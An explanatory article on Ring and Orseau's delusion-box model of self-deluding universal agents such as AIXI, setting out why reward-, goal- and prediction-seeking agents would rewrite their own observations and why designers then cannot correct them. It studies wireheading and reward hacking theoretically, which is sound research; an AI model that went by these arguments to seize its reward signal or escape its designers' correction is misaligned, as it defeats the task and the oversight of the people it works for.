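# The agent–environment boundary in the delusion-box model of self-deluding agents

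## How universal agents are modelled: an agent, an environment and a fixed channel between them

In the theory of artificial agents, self-delusion means that an agent replaces informative observations with ones that score well under its own utility function. In 2011, the AI researchers Ring and Orseau formalised the idea mathematically in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They built it on an existing model called the universal agent, an idealised decision-maker that weighs every world a computer program could describe and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Nobody could build such an agent, but only an agent with unlimited computing power is guaranteed to find the best strategy, and theorists can use that guarantee to study the limits of agents that do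 run on computers.

A universal agent is also defined as separate from its environment. It sends actions to the environment and receives observations from it, and nothing else passes between them. Researchers call this assumption the Cartesian boundary, and much of the later discussion of self-delusion depends on it.

### The loop, the history and the prior

At each step, the agent outputs an action $a$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$, and the environment returns an observation $o$ from a set $\mathcal{O}$. The history $h$ is the record of all actions and observations so far, and $|h|$ is its length. Everything the agent has learned about its world is in $h$. The model assumes that this record is complete and correct, so entries are never lost and the environment cannot edit them.

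The environment is a program, $q$, that reads the agent's actions and outputs observations. The agent does not know which program it faces, so it starts with a prior, $\rho$, which gives each candidate program a number between 0 and 1. This number is how strongly the agent believes, before any evidence, that the program is the true environment.

The agent learns by ruling out programs that are inconsistent with its history $h$. A program is consistent with $h$ if, given the actions in $h$ as input, it outputs exactly the observations in $h$, so a single wrong observation rules it out permanently. The quantity $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the programs that remain. The probability of seeing $o$ next if the agent now takes action $a$ is $\rho(o \mid ha)$, the share of that weight belonging to programs that would output $o$.

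Two functions specify the agent's goals. The utility function $u(h)$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a history $h$ of past actions and observations. It does not take the state of the world behind those observations as an input. The horizon function $w(t,k)$ sets how much weight an agent deciding at step $t$ gives to utility at a later step $k$. It might be 1 for a fixed number of steps ahead and 0 after that, or it might halve with every step of delay, which favours quick success. These two functions, the prior, and the sets of possible actions and observations fully define the agent. The definition does not include a body or a machine on which the agent runs.

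### The three equations

Ring and Orseau define the agent's behaviour in three lines:

$$a_{t_h} := \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; v_{t_h}(ha) \qquad (1)$$

$$v_t(ha) := \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao) \qquad (2)$$

$$v_t(h) := w(t,|h|)\, u(h) + \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} v_t(ha) \qquad (3)$$

Here $t_h = |h| + 1$ is the current step, $ha$ is the history $h$ followed by action $a$, and $hao$ is $ha$ followed by the resulting observation $o$.

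In line (1), the agent chooses the available action with the highest value. Line (2) gives the value of an action. Since the agent cannot know which observation will follow, it averages the values of the possible resulting histories, weighting each by the probability of its observation under $\rho$. Line (3) gives the value of a history, which is its current utility, scaled by the horizon function, plus the value of the best next action. The value of that action comes from line (2), which depends on line (3) again, so the agent plans over a tree of possible actions and observations until the horizon function has reduced further utility to nothing.

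Suppose, for example, that an agent has two levers and counts utility over two equally weighted steps. It considers only two worlds, with prior probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The left lever yields a utility of 0.5 in both worlds, while the right lever yields 1 in the first and 0 in the second. On a single step the left lever is better, with an expected utility of 0.5 against 0.4. Over two steps, if the agent pulls left first, it learns nothing about which world it is in, and its best expected total is 1.0. If it pulls right first, it learns which world it is in from the result. With probability 0.4 it gets 1 and pulls right again for another 1; with probability 0.6 it gets 0 and switches to the left lever for 0.5. The expected total is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, so the agent pulls right first.

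The agent gives up some expected utility now because an informative observation lets it choose better later. The equations account for this benefit automatically, without an added preference for exploration. Information has no other value to this kind of agent unless the utility function assigns it some.

### AIXI

The best-known universal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced and which Ring and Orseau used as their model. The three equations yield AIXI once two things are specified.

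In AIXI, each observation consists of a reward $r$ between 0 and 1 and whatever other information the environment sends. The utility function assigns each history the latest reward in it, $u(h) = r_{|h|}$. This makes AIXI a reinforcement-learning agent, whose measure of success is a signal it receives from outside.

The other is the prior. AIXI gives a program that is $|q|$ bits long the weight $2^{-|q|}$, so each additional bit halves it, and a program ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. Simple worlds begin as favourites, though no computable world starts at zero. The idea comes from Ray Solomonoff's work of the 1960s on prediction. Putting both choices in and writing the recursion out in full gives the single line in which AIXI usually appears:

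$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The alternating maxima and sums are lines (1) to (3) written out for each step from the present one, $k$, to the last one that counts, $m$. The bracket is the total reward along one possible future. The last sum is the total weight of all programs that would produce that future. $U$ is the universal computer that runs the programs, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$.

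AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Another agent may well do better in any one environment. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, while granting that it is more a formal definition than an algorithm. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that Bayesian agents such as AIXI typically function well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses, an assumption known as realizability. AIXI meets this condition for any computable world that it acts on from outside, because its hypotheses include every such world. This does not show that AIXI could meet the condition from inside a world.

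AIXI is uncomputable. Orseau and Ring (2012) observe in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that an agent built to this specification would compute forever and never act. Hutter described AIXI in 2012 as limit-computable, meaning that a program could produce a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but could never signal that it had settled. Later results suggest that AIXI may be even harder to compute than that, unless nearly optimal actions are enough.

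Since the reward is part of the observation, anything that controls the observation also controls the utility. An agent is wireheading if it gains reward by taking over the reward signal or its sensor instead of doing the task the reward was for. The term goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats could stimulate the reward circuitry of their own brains through implanted electrodes. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Muehlhauser compared those rats to the agents that take control of their own inputs in Ring and Orseau's model.

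### What makes the picture Cartesian

René Descartes held that mind and body are distinct substances that act on each other. Similarly, the universal agent deliberates outside its environment, and actions and observations connect the two. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist". Its actions adapt to what it observes, but no event in the environment can overwrite its policy, the fixed rule that turns histories into actions.

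The usual comparison is with a person playing a video game, whom Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call Alexei in *Embedded Agency*. Alexei learns about the game only from the screen and affects it only through the controller. He may be unsure which game he is playing, and he may try things out to learn, but he never has to wonder whether the game will alter his brain, because nothing in the game can reach it. He can treat himself as an unchanging, indivisible atom. AIXI has roughly the same relationship to its environment, except that Alexei and his console are both physical objects. AIXI is uncomputable while every environment it considers is computable, so the agent is made of what Demski and Garrabrant call "a more powerful sort of stuff" than the world it acts on.

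Because of this mismatch, AIXI has no hypothesis in which it is part of the environment. A world with a working AIXI inside it would have to contain an uncomputable process, and AIXI's hypotheses include no such world. The agent therefore cannot learn from observation that it is part of the environment.

The dualism applies only to the agent's mind, meaning the process that selects actions. The agent's body can be part of the environment. Orseau explained this to Muehlhauser with the example of a falling anvil. If a robot's sensors and limbs belong to the environment, an agent in the traditional framework can predict that the anvil will destroy them, after which no more information or reward will arrive and no action will have any effect. It can therefore have reason to step aside, but it cannot represent damage to the process that makes its predictions.

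Orseau thought the framework was quite safe to use as long as the skull and brain could be treated as unbreakable, ageless and immune to drugs, heat and magnetic fields. If any of these conditions fails, the agent may no longer compute in the way it assumes it will. Assuming that they hold often does little harm for people, but Orseau thought the assumption was much weaker for software, because source code is easier to tamper with than a brain and advanced systems are likely to face a great many attempts.

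### Orseau and Ring's four papers

People who work with robots already knew this, as Orseau admitted. The framework had survived because it lets its users avoid some complications, which he and Ring set out to study. Over two years they wrote four papers that remove the boundary between agent and environment in stages. The third, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, describes the plan as forcing the agent, "bit by bit", to live in the same universe that we do.

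In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the agent rewrite its own code and let the environment read that code but not change it, so the environment could respond to the agent's program. They examined whether various kinds of agent would accept what they called the Simpleton Gambit and modify themselves to their own detriment.

The delusion-box paper came next, in the same year, and its two halves treat the boundary differently. In the first half, the agent gains control over its own observations, but its code remains outside the world, where nothing can modify it. This makes the environment unusual but leaves the Cartesian boundary intact. In the second half, the code moves into the environment, which can both read and write it, so the agent can for the first time lose its program to outside interference. Even then, an external, infinitely fast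 device executes whatever code the environment returns. Ring and Orseau also warn that they mostly offer "statements" backed by "arguments", with proofs only where they could give them, so not all of the paper's conclusions are theorems.

Orseau and Ring's third paper, from 2012, let the environment alter the agent's record of its past, the history $h$ that the three equations assume is correct. To study this problem in isolation, they put the program, which the environment could reach in the second paper, back out of reach. The fourth paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, places both program and memory in the environment and then removes the external device, so that the environment itself computes the agent. They compare this last framework to physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and the older one to dualism.

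Each step made the model harder to work with. Some readers objected that the final framework was too general and had lost what makes something an agent by dropping fixed inputs and outputs. Orseau replied that even a stone can be described in terms of inputs and outputs, as a system that ignores its inputs and always outputs the same value. He added that the real world is like the new framework, since an artificial agent that can copy itself and spread over many machines is hard to identify as a single entity.

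## How the delusion box works and which agents use it

A designer who writes a utility function has to guard against ways of scoring well that defeat its purpose. In Ring and Orseau's example, a robot earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The designer hopes it will explore, but the robot soon discovers that turning in circles is an optimal way to earn the reward. An agent that can act on its surroundings can probably also act on whatever supplies its inputs, and the shortcuts there are more serious. The delusion box is a simplified model of all such shortcuts, including reprogramming the hardware that delivers the agent's reward.

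### The construction

The model divides everything outside the agent into two parts. The inner environment is the ordinary world. The delusion box sits between that world and the agent, and every observation passes through it. Together they form the global environment, which is all the agent interacts with. Neither part can directly change the agent's program, memory or utility calculation.

Each action also has two parts:

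$$a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$$

The inner environment receives only $a^e_t$, an ordinary action such as a movement, and responds with an observation $o^e_t$. The box receives $d_t$, which is a program, and runs it on that observation. The agent gets the output:

$$o_t = d(a_t, o^e_t)$$

Suppose the inner environment sends a cleaning robot a camera image of a dirty floor and a reward of 0.2. If $d_t$ is the identity function, the robot receives both unchanged. A different program could keep the image and replace the reward with 1, or discard both and send the robot a picture of a clean floor. The box starts with the identity function, so observations stay accurate until the agent chooses another program.

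Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment cannot read $d_t$. They make this assumption for simplicity and to emphasise how much control the agent has over its immediate surroundings. As a result, given the same ordinary actions, the inner environment behaves the same way whether or not the agent rewrites its observations.

The history contains $a_t$ and $o_t$, so it includes the program that the agent chose and the altered observation, but not the original observation. The agent need not have any false beliefs about what it is doing. A robot that overwrites its reward with 1 can know that the 1 comes from its own program, but its utility function takes only the history as input, and a reward of 1 counts the same whatever its origin.

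The three equations of the universal agent need no change, because an inner environment plus a box is another computable program. The agent does not know beforehand that its actions have two parts and has to learn this from experience. $P(DB)$ is the probability it currently assigns to worlds that contain a delusion box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to make $P(DB)$ as high as their arguments require. Their results therefore do not show how the agent would become confident enough that it has a box.

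### The four agents

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in their utility and horizon functions. In the table, $t$ is the step at which the agent decides, $k$ is a later step, and $m$ is a constant.

| Agent | Utility $u(h)$ | Horizon $w(t,k)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward in $h$ | 1 if $k-t \le m$, otherwise 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations first satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | $2^{t-k}$ |
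| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the observation correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 if $k-t \le m$, otherwise 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | 1 if $k-t = m$, otherwise 0 |

The reward-seeking agent is the reinforcement-learning agent of the previous section, and AIXI is a special case of it. The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once, so its total utility never exceeds 1. Its horizon function halves that utility for each step of delay. Whether it has reached the goal depends only on the observations. The prediction-seeking agent guesses the observation that is most probable under $\rho$.

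The knowledge-seeking agent's utility rises as observations rule programs out, since each exclusion lowers $\rho(h)$. The horizon function counts only the moment exactly $m$ steps ahead, so the agent will accept learning little now if it can know more then. (The value $-\rho(h)$ lies between −1 and 0, outside the usual range for utilities, but adding 1 would correct this without changing any choice.)

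Every agent also has an informed variant, which plans with full knowledge of the true environment. In line (2) of the equations, the true probabilities of observations replace the agent's estimates, but the utility function stays the same. An informed prediction-seeking agent still has to guess with $\rho$, and an informed knowledge-seeking agent still tries to lower $\rho(h)$, even though it already knows the environment. Ring and Orseau use these variants as benchmarks and expect each learning agent to converge to its informed counterpart.

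### The reward-seeking agent

Since the reward is part of the observation, the agent can program the box to return a reward of 1 at every step. Statement 1 is that the agent will do so. The argument compares the expected reward per step with and without the box.

If the agent tries to use a box and there is one, it gets 1. If there is none, the attempt may earn nothing. Its expected reward is at least

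$$v_{\text{box}} \ge P(DB) \cdot 1$$

Let $\bar{r}$ be the expected reward without the box. If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets $\bar{r}$ in a world that has a box, and no more than 1 in a world that has none:

$$v_{\text{no box}} \le P(DB)\,\bar{r} + (1-P(DB)) \cdot 1 = 1 - P(DB)(1-\bar{r})$$

The agent will certainly use the box once the lower bound on using it exceeds the upper bound on not using it:

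$$P(DB) > 1 - P(DB)(1-\bar{r}) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}$$

An agent that would earn nothing without the box uses it once $P(DB)$ passes 0.50. The threshold rises to about 0.67 when $\bar{r} = 0.5$ and about 0.91 when $\bar{r} = 0.9$, because an agent that does better without the box has less to gain from using it.

These thresholds are conservative because they compare the worst outcome for trying the box with the best outcome for leaving it alone. Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent uses the box no later than this, and it may start much earlier. Suppose the agent expects 0.5 per step unless it uses a box that really exists, which yields 1. Leaving the box alone then yields 0.5 and trying it yields $0.5 + 0.5 \cdot P(DB)$, so any probability above zero is enough for the agent to try it.

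*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that the argument does not depend on AIXI's particular prior. Ring and Orseau note that an agent built as a Gödel machine would also use the box. A Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change will increase its expected utility, and using the box increases it.

The assumption about $P(DB)$ is easier to question, because AIXI may never explore enough to find out what a box can do. Leike (2016) proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that for any computable deterministic policy, there is a prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects more than a negligible reward from doing so. This prior gives very high probability to worlds in which any deviation brings zero reward forever. If the policy leaves the box alone and its expected reward stays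 above that negligible level, AIXI never learns what the box does.

This is an odd kind of safety, since the same agent would also miss every legitimate opportunity. Researchers have designed variants that explore more. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds bursts of information-seeking to AIXI. Thompson sampling picks an environment at random, weighted by its current probability, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. According to Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, both are asymptotically optimal in a weak sense, meaning that the gap between the value they achieve and the best achievable value, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. In a world with a delusion box, the best achievable reward is 1 at every step. Better exploration therefore makes Statement 1 harder to escape, because an agent with this guarantee must end up using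 the box nearly all the time unless the inner environment gives almost as much reward.

### The goal-seeking agent

According to Statement 2, the goal-seeking agent will also use the box. The agent's goal is a condition on observations, and the box can produce any observations the agent chooses. The only drawback is the time it takes to produce them.

Let $|o^+|$ be the length of the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal, and let $l$ be the number of actions the agent needs to reach it without the box. Success after $n$ steps is worth $2^{-n}$. Using the box is then worth at least $P(DB) \cdot 2^{-|o^+|}$. Without it the agent can expect no more than $2^{-l}$, whether or not the world has a box. The agent uses the box no later than when

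$$P(DB) > 2^{|o^+| - l}$$

Suppose the goal is to see three indicator lights come on one after another, and unlocking the door that triggers them takes ten actions. The box can show the three lights in three steps. Success through the box is worth $2^{-3}$, or one eighth, while success through the door is worth $2^{-10}$, or less than a thousandth. The agent will therefore abandon the door for the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above $2^{3-10} = 2^{-7}$, about 0.008, which is less than one per cent.

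If the door took only four actions, the threshold would be 0.5, and each further action halves it. If it took three, the threshold would be 1 and the box would offer no advantage. The box's advantage comes mostly from the agent's impatience. If the horizon function gave every step equal weight, an agent that was sure of reaching its goal through the door would gain nothing from arriving sooner.

### The prediction-seeking agent

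A prediction-seeking agent earns utility whenever it guesses its next observation correctly. It will make only a limited number of mistakes in an unfamiliar world. If there are two possible observations, the agent guesses the one predicted by the programs with more total weight, so a wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The remaining weight can never fall below that of the true program $q$, because no observation rules that program out. The agent can therefore make at most about $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ errors. Under AIXI's prior, this number is the length of $q$ in bits, so the agent can make more errors in a more complex world.

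An agent needs far fewer errors to learn that its world contains a box than to learn which world it is in. Let $Q_B$ be the set of all environments with a box, and $q_b$ the true one among them. The agent settles on $Q_B$ sooner because the whole set has more prior weight than any single member. If box worlds together had one sixteenth of the prior weight, about four errors would be enough, whereas identifying $q_b$ could take about 100 if its program is 100 bits long.

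Once box worlds hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to output something predictable, such as an endless string of zeros, and every guess from then on is right. This is the argument for Statement 3. In a deterministic world, the agent avoids only a limited number of errors this way, since it would eventually have learned to predict the inner environment anyway. But its utility function places no value on the inner environment itself, so even a small reduction in errors is enough reason to use the box.

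Using the delusion box blinds some agents to the inner environment. A reward-seeking agent can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact, but a prediction-seeking agent has to replace the whole observation, because any part that came from the inner environment might surprise it. The goal-seeking agent also has to substitute its own observations for the real ones. Ring and Orseau liken the reward-seeking agent's behaviour to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and to receive information. They think the agents that blind themselves resemble human drug users more closely.

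### The knowledge-seeking agent

A knowledge-seeking agent learns most when an observation violates its expectations, so it looks for the observations that a prediction-seeking agent avoids. According to Statement 4, the optimal (informed) knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the box.

The agent tries to minimize $\rho(h)$. If it programs the box to always return 0, it may rule out worlds without a box, but every world with a box yields the same observation, whatever its inner environment. All the worlds in $Q_B$ therefore remain, and $\rho(h)$ cannot fall below their total weight, $\rho(Q_B)$. To get closer to $\rho(q_b)$, the smaller weight of the true world alone, the agent has to let observations through from the inner environment.

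With four equally likely worlds, two of which have a box, a constant program can lower $\rho(h)$ from 1 to 0.5 at best, and it stays there as long as the program remains constant. If the inner environments of the two box worlds behave differently, one unaltered observation can then lower $\rho(h)$ to 0.25.

The word "consistently" leaves room for occasional use. The agent can learn whether its world has a box by testing for one. It also loses no information by running a program that relabels its observations one for one, because it can work out the originals. But it has reason to avoid permanently using a program that destroys information.

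Orseau's shorter explanation to Muehlhauser was that knowledge cannot be faked. An agent cannot use its environment to give itself new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put there. He suspected, but was not certain, that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property. He also distinguished seeking knowledge from wanting to be able to predict every possible future. An agent that wants the latter might jump into a trap where it sees the same thing whatever it does, since its predictions would then be perfect. The knowledge-seeking agent gives such a trap no value.

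An agent that avoids the box does not necessarily do useful work. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes the knowledge-seeking agent as needing no teacher and aiming only to explore its world optimally. A designer who wants it to clean floors has no obvious way to specify that task.

### Statements and theorems

None of these four statements is a theorem. *Model-based Utility Functions* accepts the conclusions about the three agents that use the box, but says the arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that the general framework of universal agents hints at a wide class of utility functions but does not develop it rigorously.

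The gap matters most for Statement 4. Its argument covers an agent that already knows the true environment, but the 2011 paper then claims that, of the four *learning* agents, only the knowledge-seeking one will avoid constantly using the box. That claim depends on the expectation that the learning agent will come to behave like the informed one.

Orseau's 2011 paper on knowledge-seeking agents partly justifies this. It proves that the learning agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, meaning that the gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero without any averaging over time. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) states that the result covers all deterministic computable environments. An agent with this guarantee cannot use the box forever if doing so is clearly worse than exploring. However, the guarantee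 applies only in the long run and does not limit how much time the agent might spend with the box first.

### Noise

Restricting the result to deterministic environments hides a serious defect. In a deterministic world, each program predicts a single observation at each step, so an observation that surprises the agent must have ruled out at least one program. In a stochastic world, an environment assigns probabilities to several observations, and $\rho(h)$ becomes the overall probability the agent assigned to its history. That probability falls whenever something improbable happens, even if it happened by pure chance and the agent learns nothing from it.

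Aslanides and colleagues explain this by splitting the agent's prediction into two factors. The probability of an observation $e$ is

$$\xi(e) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \, \nu(e)$$

where $w_\nu$ is the agent's current confidence in environment $\nu$, and $\nu(e)$ is the probability of $e$ in that environment. If $\nu(e)$ can only be 0 or 1, any doubt about the next observation has to come from the weights $w_\nu$, which is doubt that the agent can reduce by learning. If $\nu(e)$ can lie in between, some of the doubt comes from the environment itself, and a utility function that depends only on $\xi$ cannot separate the two.

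In a simple example, an agent considers two worlds equally likely. In both, a screen shows one of 16 pictures at random each time the agent looks. There is also a door, with a red room behind it in one world and a blue room in the other. The agent can learn which world it is in by opening the door, but not by looking at the screen. The table gives the utility of doing each once for three versions of the knowledge-seeking agent.

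| Utility function | Looking at the screen | Opening the door |
|---|---|---|
| $-\rho(h)$, as in the delusion-box paper | −0.0625 | −0.5 |
| $-\log_2 \rho(h)$ | 4 | 1 |
| Reduction in uncertainty, in bits | 0 | 1 |

An agent with either of the upper two utility functions prefers the screen at every step, because each look divides $\rho(h)$ by 16, while opening the door would only halve it. Orseau acknowledged in his interview with Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion.

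The defect can also make Statement 4 false. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the agent avoids the box provided that the box programs cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. If the agent could add a source of randomness to its program, it could make the box output pure noise, which is harder to predict than almost anything in the inner environment. An agent that maximises $-\rho(h)$ would then have good reason to use the box all the time.

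The logarithmic version can fail even without random pictures. Solomonoff's prior includes programs that stop producing output, so the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Leike constructs an example with two equally likely worlds. With probability 0.1, action α yields a 0 in one world and a 1 in the other; otherwise the world ends. Action β yields a 0 in both worlds with probability 0.5. The agent can learn which world it is in only by taking α, but α's expected utility is about 0.43 and β's is 0.5, so the agent chooses β.

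Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, repaired the noise problem by changing the utility function. Their agent, KL-KSA, earns utility for becoming less uncertain about which environment is the true one. Its utility is the information gain, the difference between the entropy of its beliefs before and after an observation:

$$u = \mathrm{Ent}(w) - \mathrm{Ent}(w \mid e), \qquad \mathrm{Ent}(w) = -\sum_\nu w_\nu \log_2 w_\nu$$

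In the example, the agent starts with one bit of uncertainty. The screen leaves all of it in place, and the door removes it.

The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. *AIXIjs* (2017) includes a derivation showing that the expected information gain from an action equals

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu \, \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi)$$

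Expected information gain is the average distance between each candidate environment's predictions and the agent's overall prediction. The more the candidates' predictions about an action's result differ, the more the agent values that action. If they all predict the same noise, the distance is zero. Leike notes that expected information gain equals the expected value of $-\log_2 \rho(h)$ in deterministic environments, so the two differ only in stochastic ones.

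*AIXIjs*, a thesis and software demonstration, tests the three agents on a grid with one tile that generates random observations. The agents that maximise $-\rho(h)$ and $-\log \rho(h)$ get stuck on the noisy tile and fail to explore. KL-KSA ignores it and explores the rest of the grid. The grid is tiny and the agents only approximate their ideal versions, but they behave as the calculation predicts.

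Orseau and colleagues also show that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. AIXI is guaranteed only to eventually learn the value of the policy it follows. The new utility function also removes the agent's incentive to use a randomised delusion box. Once the agent knows that it has a box, every world it still considers possible predicts the same noise from the same program, so it expects to gain no information from running that program.

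## What the model keeps outside the world

The delusion box lets the agent change what it observes by modifying its inputs "before they touch its sensors", as Ring and Orseau put it. Nothing in the basic model can interfere with an observation after that point, and the agent always stores it, learns from it and scores it without error. Some of the results about self-delusion depend heavily on this protection.

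### What neither the agent nor the world can change

The link from the box to the agent delivers every observation exactly as the box produced it, so an agent that programs a reward of 1 receives a reward of 1. Random faults in the link would not necessarily stop a reward-seeking agent from preferring the box. If a tenth of all rewards arrived as 0, for example, unaltered and altered rewards would lose value in the same proportion. A link that lost only altered rewards would make the box less attractive, but the inner environment cannot cause such losses.

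Nothing can edit the stored history, so the agent's predictions and utility function are always based on what it actually did and received, including every program it has sent to the box. An agent with altered memories would lack this accurate record.

The utility calculation is a mathematical function, with no hardware that could fail. The box can change the function's input but cannot make it return 1 for a history worth 0. This is why the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves to the inner environment to maximize their utility. If they could write directly to their score, they could set it to the maximum and still observe the inner environment.

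The fixed prior matters most for the knowledge-seeking agent. Because $\rho$ never changes, the agent can raise its utility, $-\rho(h)$, only through new observations. If the prior were instead a table in a robot's memory, and the robot computed its utility from whatever values the table held, it could halve every entry and score as if it had learned something. When Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment, he was describing an agent whose prior lies outside that environment.

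The agent's program is equally safe. Its designers belong to the inner environment and can reach the agent only through its observations, so they cannot reprogram it. An agent that decides to use the box from now on can therefore count on making the same choice tomorrow. The designers can withhold reward, but a reward-seeking agent is unaffected if it overwrites the reward it receives.

The agent has unlimited computation, so it never overlooks a better plan. It compares every program it could send to the box, and the world doesn't change while it does so. An agent with less computing power might never find a box program that satisfies a complicated goal, or might spend longer searching than the goal is worth. The box has no computing limits either, since it returns its output within the same step however long the program is.

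The agent loses no reward, energy or time by using the box, and it can still take an ordinary action in the same step. A cleaning robot could overwrite its reward and sweep the floor at the same time, but it would have no reason to sweep, because once it is certain of receiving 1 whatever else it does, all its ordinary actions have the same value. Ring and Orseau break ties lexicographically, so the robot takes whichever of the best actions comes first in the list. Depending on the order, it might sweep, stand still or knock over the furniture.

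Nothing in the inner environment can read the box program, damage the box or disconnect it. The agent cannot die either, and Ring and Orseau point out that immortal agents "have nothing to lose by using the delusion box". With the box, the agent has no reason to dodge Orseau's falling anvil, since an indestructible box would still deliver a reward of 1 after the anvil landed.

### Delusion without deception

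An agent can use the delusion box without holding any false beliefs, so it need not be deluded in the ordinary sense. Ring and Orseau do not argue this explicitly, but it follows from their definitions.

After a history $h$, the agent's confidence in the true environment $q$ is

$$\rho(q \mid h) = \frac{\rho(q)}{\rho(h)}$$

In a deterministic world, no observation can rule out the true environment, so the numerator never changes. The denominator falls whenever an observation rules out another environment, and it never rises. The agent's confidence in the true environment therefore never goes down, whatever program it gives the box.

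Suppose a cleaning robot knows that it has a box but not whether the floor is dirty. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to a world with a dirty floor and 0.3 to a world with a clean one. It then programs the box to show a picture of a clean floor. Because the program is part of the history, the picture is certain in both worlds, and seeing it doesn't change their probabilities. The robot still believes, with a probability of 0.7, that the floor is dirty, so it expects to see dirt if it switches the box back to the identity function.

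Now suppose a second robot starts with the same beliefs but has no box, and a prankster tapes a photograph of a clean floor over its camera. If the robot has not considered pranks, the photograph rules out the dirty world, and the robot becomes certain that the floor is clean. A universal agent would leave some weight on worlds with pranksters, but it could still be badly wrong for a while. Both robots receive the same image. The second is deceived because nothing in its history shows where the image came from.

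The first robot loses information. While it runs a constant program, its probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3, and it never finds out about the floor. Ring and Orseau note that the reward-seeking agent keeps its capacity to reason and to receive information, so it can avoid even this loss. They write that from the agent's perspective, "it is just doing its job".

If the second robot had better evidence, such as finding the photograph, it would stop trusting the picture. The first robot already knows where its picture comes from, so better evidence would not change its behaviour. A designer would have to take away the box or change what the robot values.

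The argument holds only if the robot's history is protected, since a robot that forgot its own box program would be in much the same position as the prankster's victim. The robot must also have learned what its box does. Until then, it may mispredict the effects of its actions, as any learning agent may, and it will correct its beliefs when its predictions fail.

### One lever, two descriptions

An observer who calls the agent deluded has to know where the inner environment ends and the box begins. The modeller draws that line, and the agent may be unable to find it. This argument also follows from the definitions and is not in Ring and Orseau's paper, although they do remark that the whole environment, including the box, is "like any other environment" with one particular property.

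Suppose an agent has only two outputs, L and N, and observes only a reward. L pulls a lever and N does nothing. Two modellers describe the same set-up differently.

| Agent's output | Honest-pay description | Overwritten-pay description | Reward the agent observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | The lever pays 1 and the box passes it on | The lever pays 0 and the box replaces it with 1 | 1 |
| N | There is no pay and the box passes on 0 | There is no pay and the box passes on 0 | 0 |

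The agent's three equations contain only its outputs, its observations and functions of the two. An agent starts with the same empty history under either description, so it chooses the same first output. It then observes the same reward, so its histories under the two descriptions still match, and the same holds at every later step. Every universal agent therefore acts the same way under both descriptions, whatever its utility function.

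The agent may still consider one description more probable. If the program for honest pay is three bits shorter than the program for overwritten pay, AIXI's prior gives the shorter program eight times the weight. The two programs make the same predictions, so every observation fits both equally well. The ratio will still be eight to one after a million pulls, and it will never affect a decision.

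One might object that a real delusion box accepts any program. If the agent could pull the lever while running the identity function, it would see the true pay. This assumes that the agent knows which of its outputs stands for the identity function. Let $r$ be the pay in the honest description and $d$ the program that the agent chooses, so that it observes $d(r)$. A second modeller can say that the lever really pays $1-r$, and that the same output stands for a different program, $d'(x) = d(1-x)$. The agent then observes

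$$d'(1-r) = d(1-(1-r)) = d(r)$$

The two descriptions give the same observations for every program and every amount of reward. One modeller describes an observed reward of 1 as honest, and the other describes it as a reward of 0 that the box has inverted. Both descriptions obey the rule that the inner environment cannot read the program. Ring and Orseau also stipulate that the box starts with the identity function, which favours the honest description, but their agent does not know that it has a box, let alone how the box starts.

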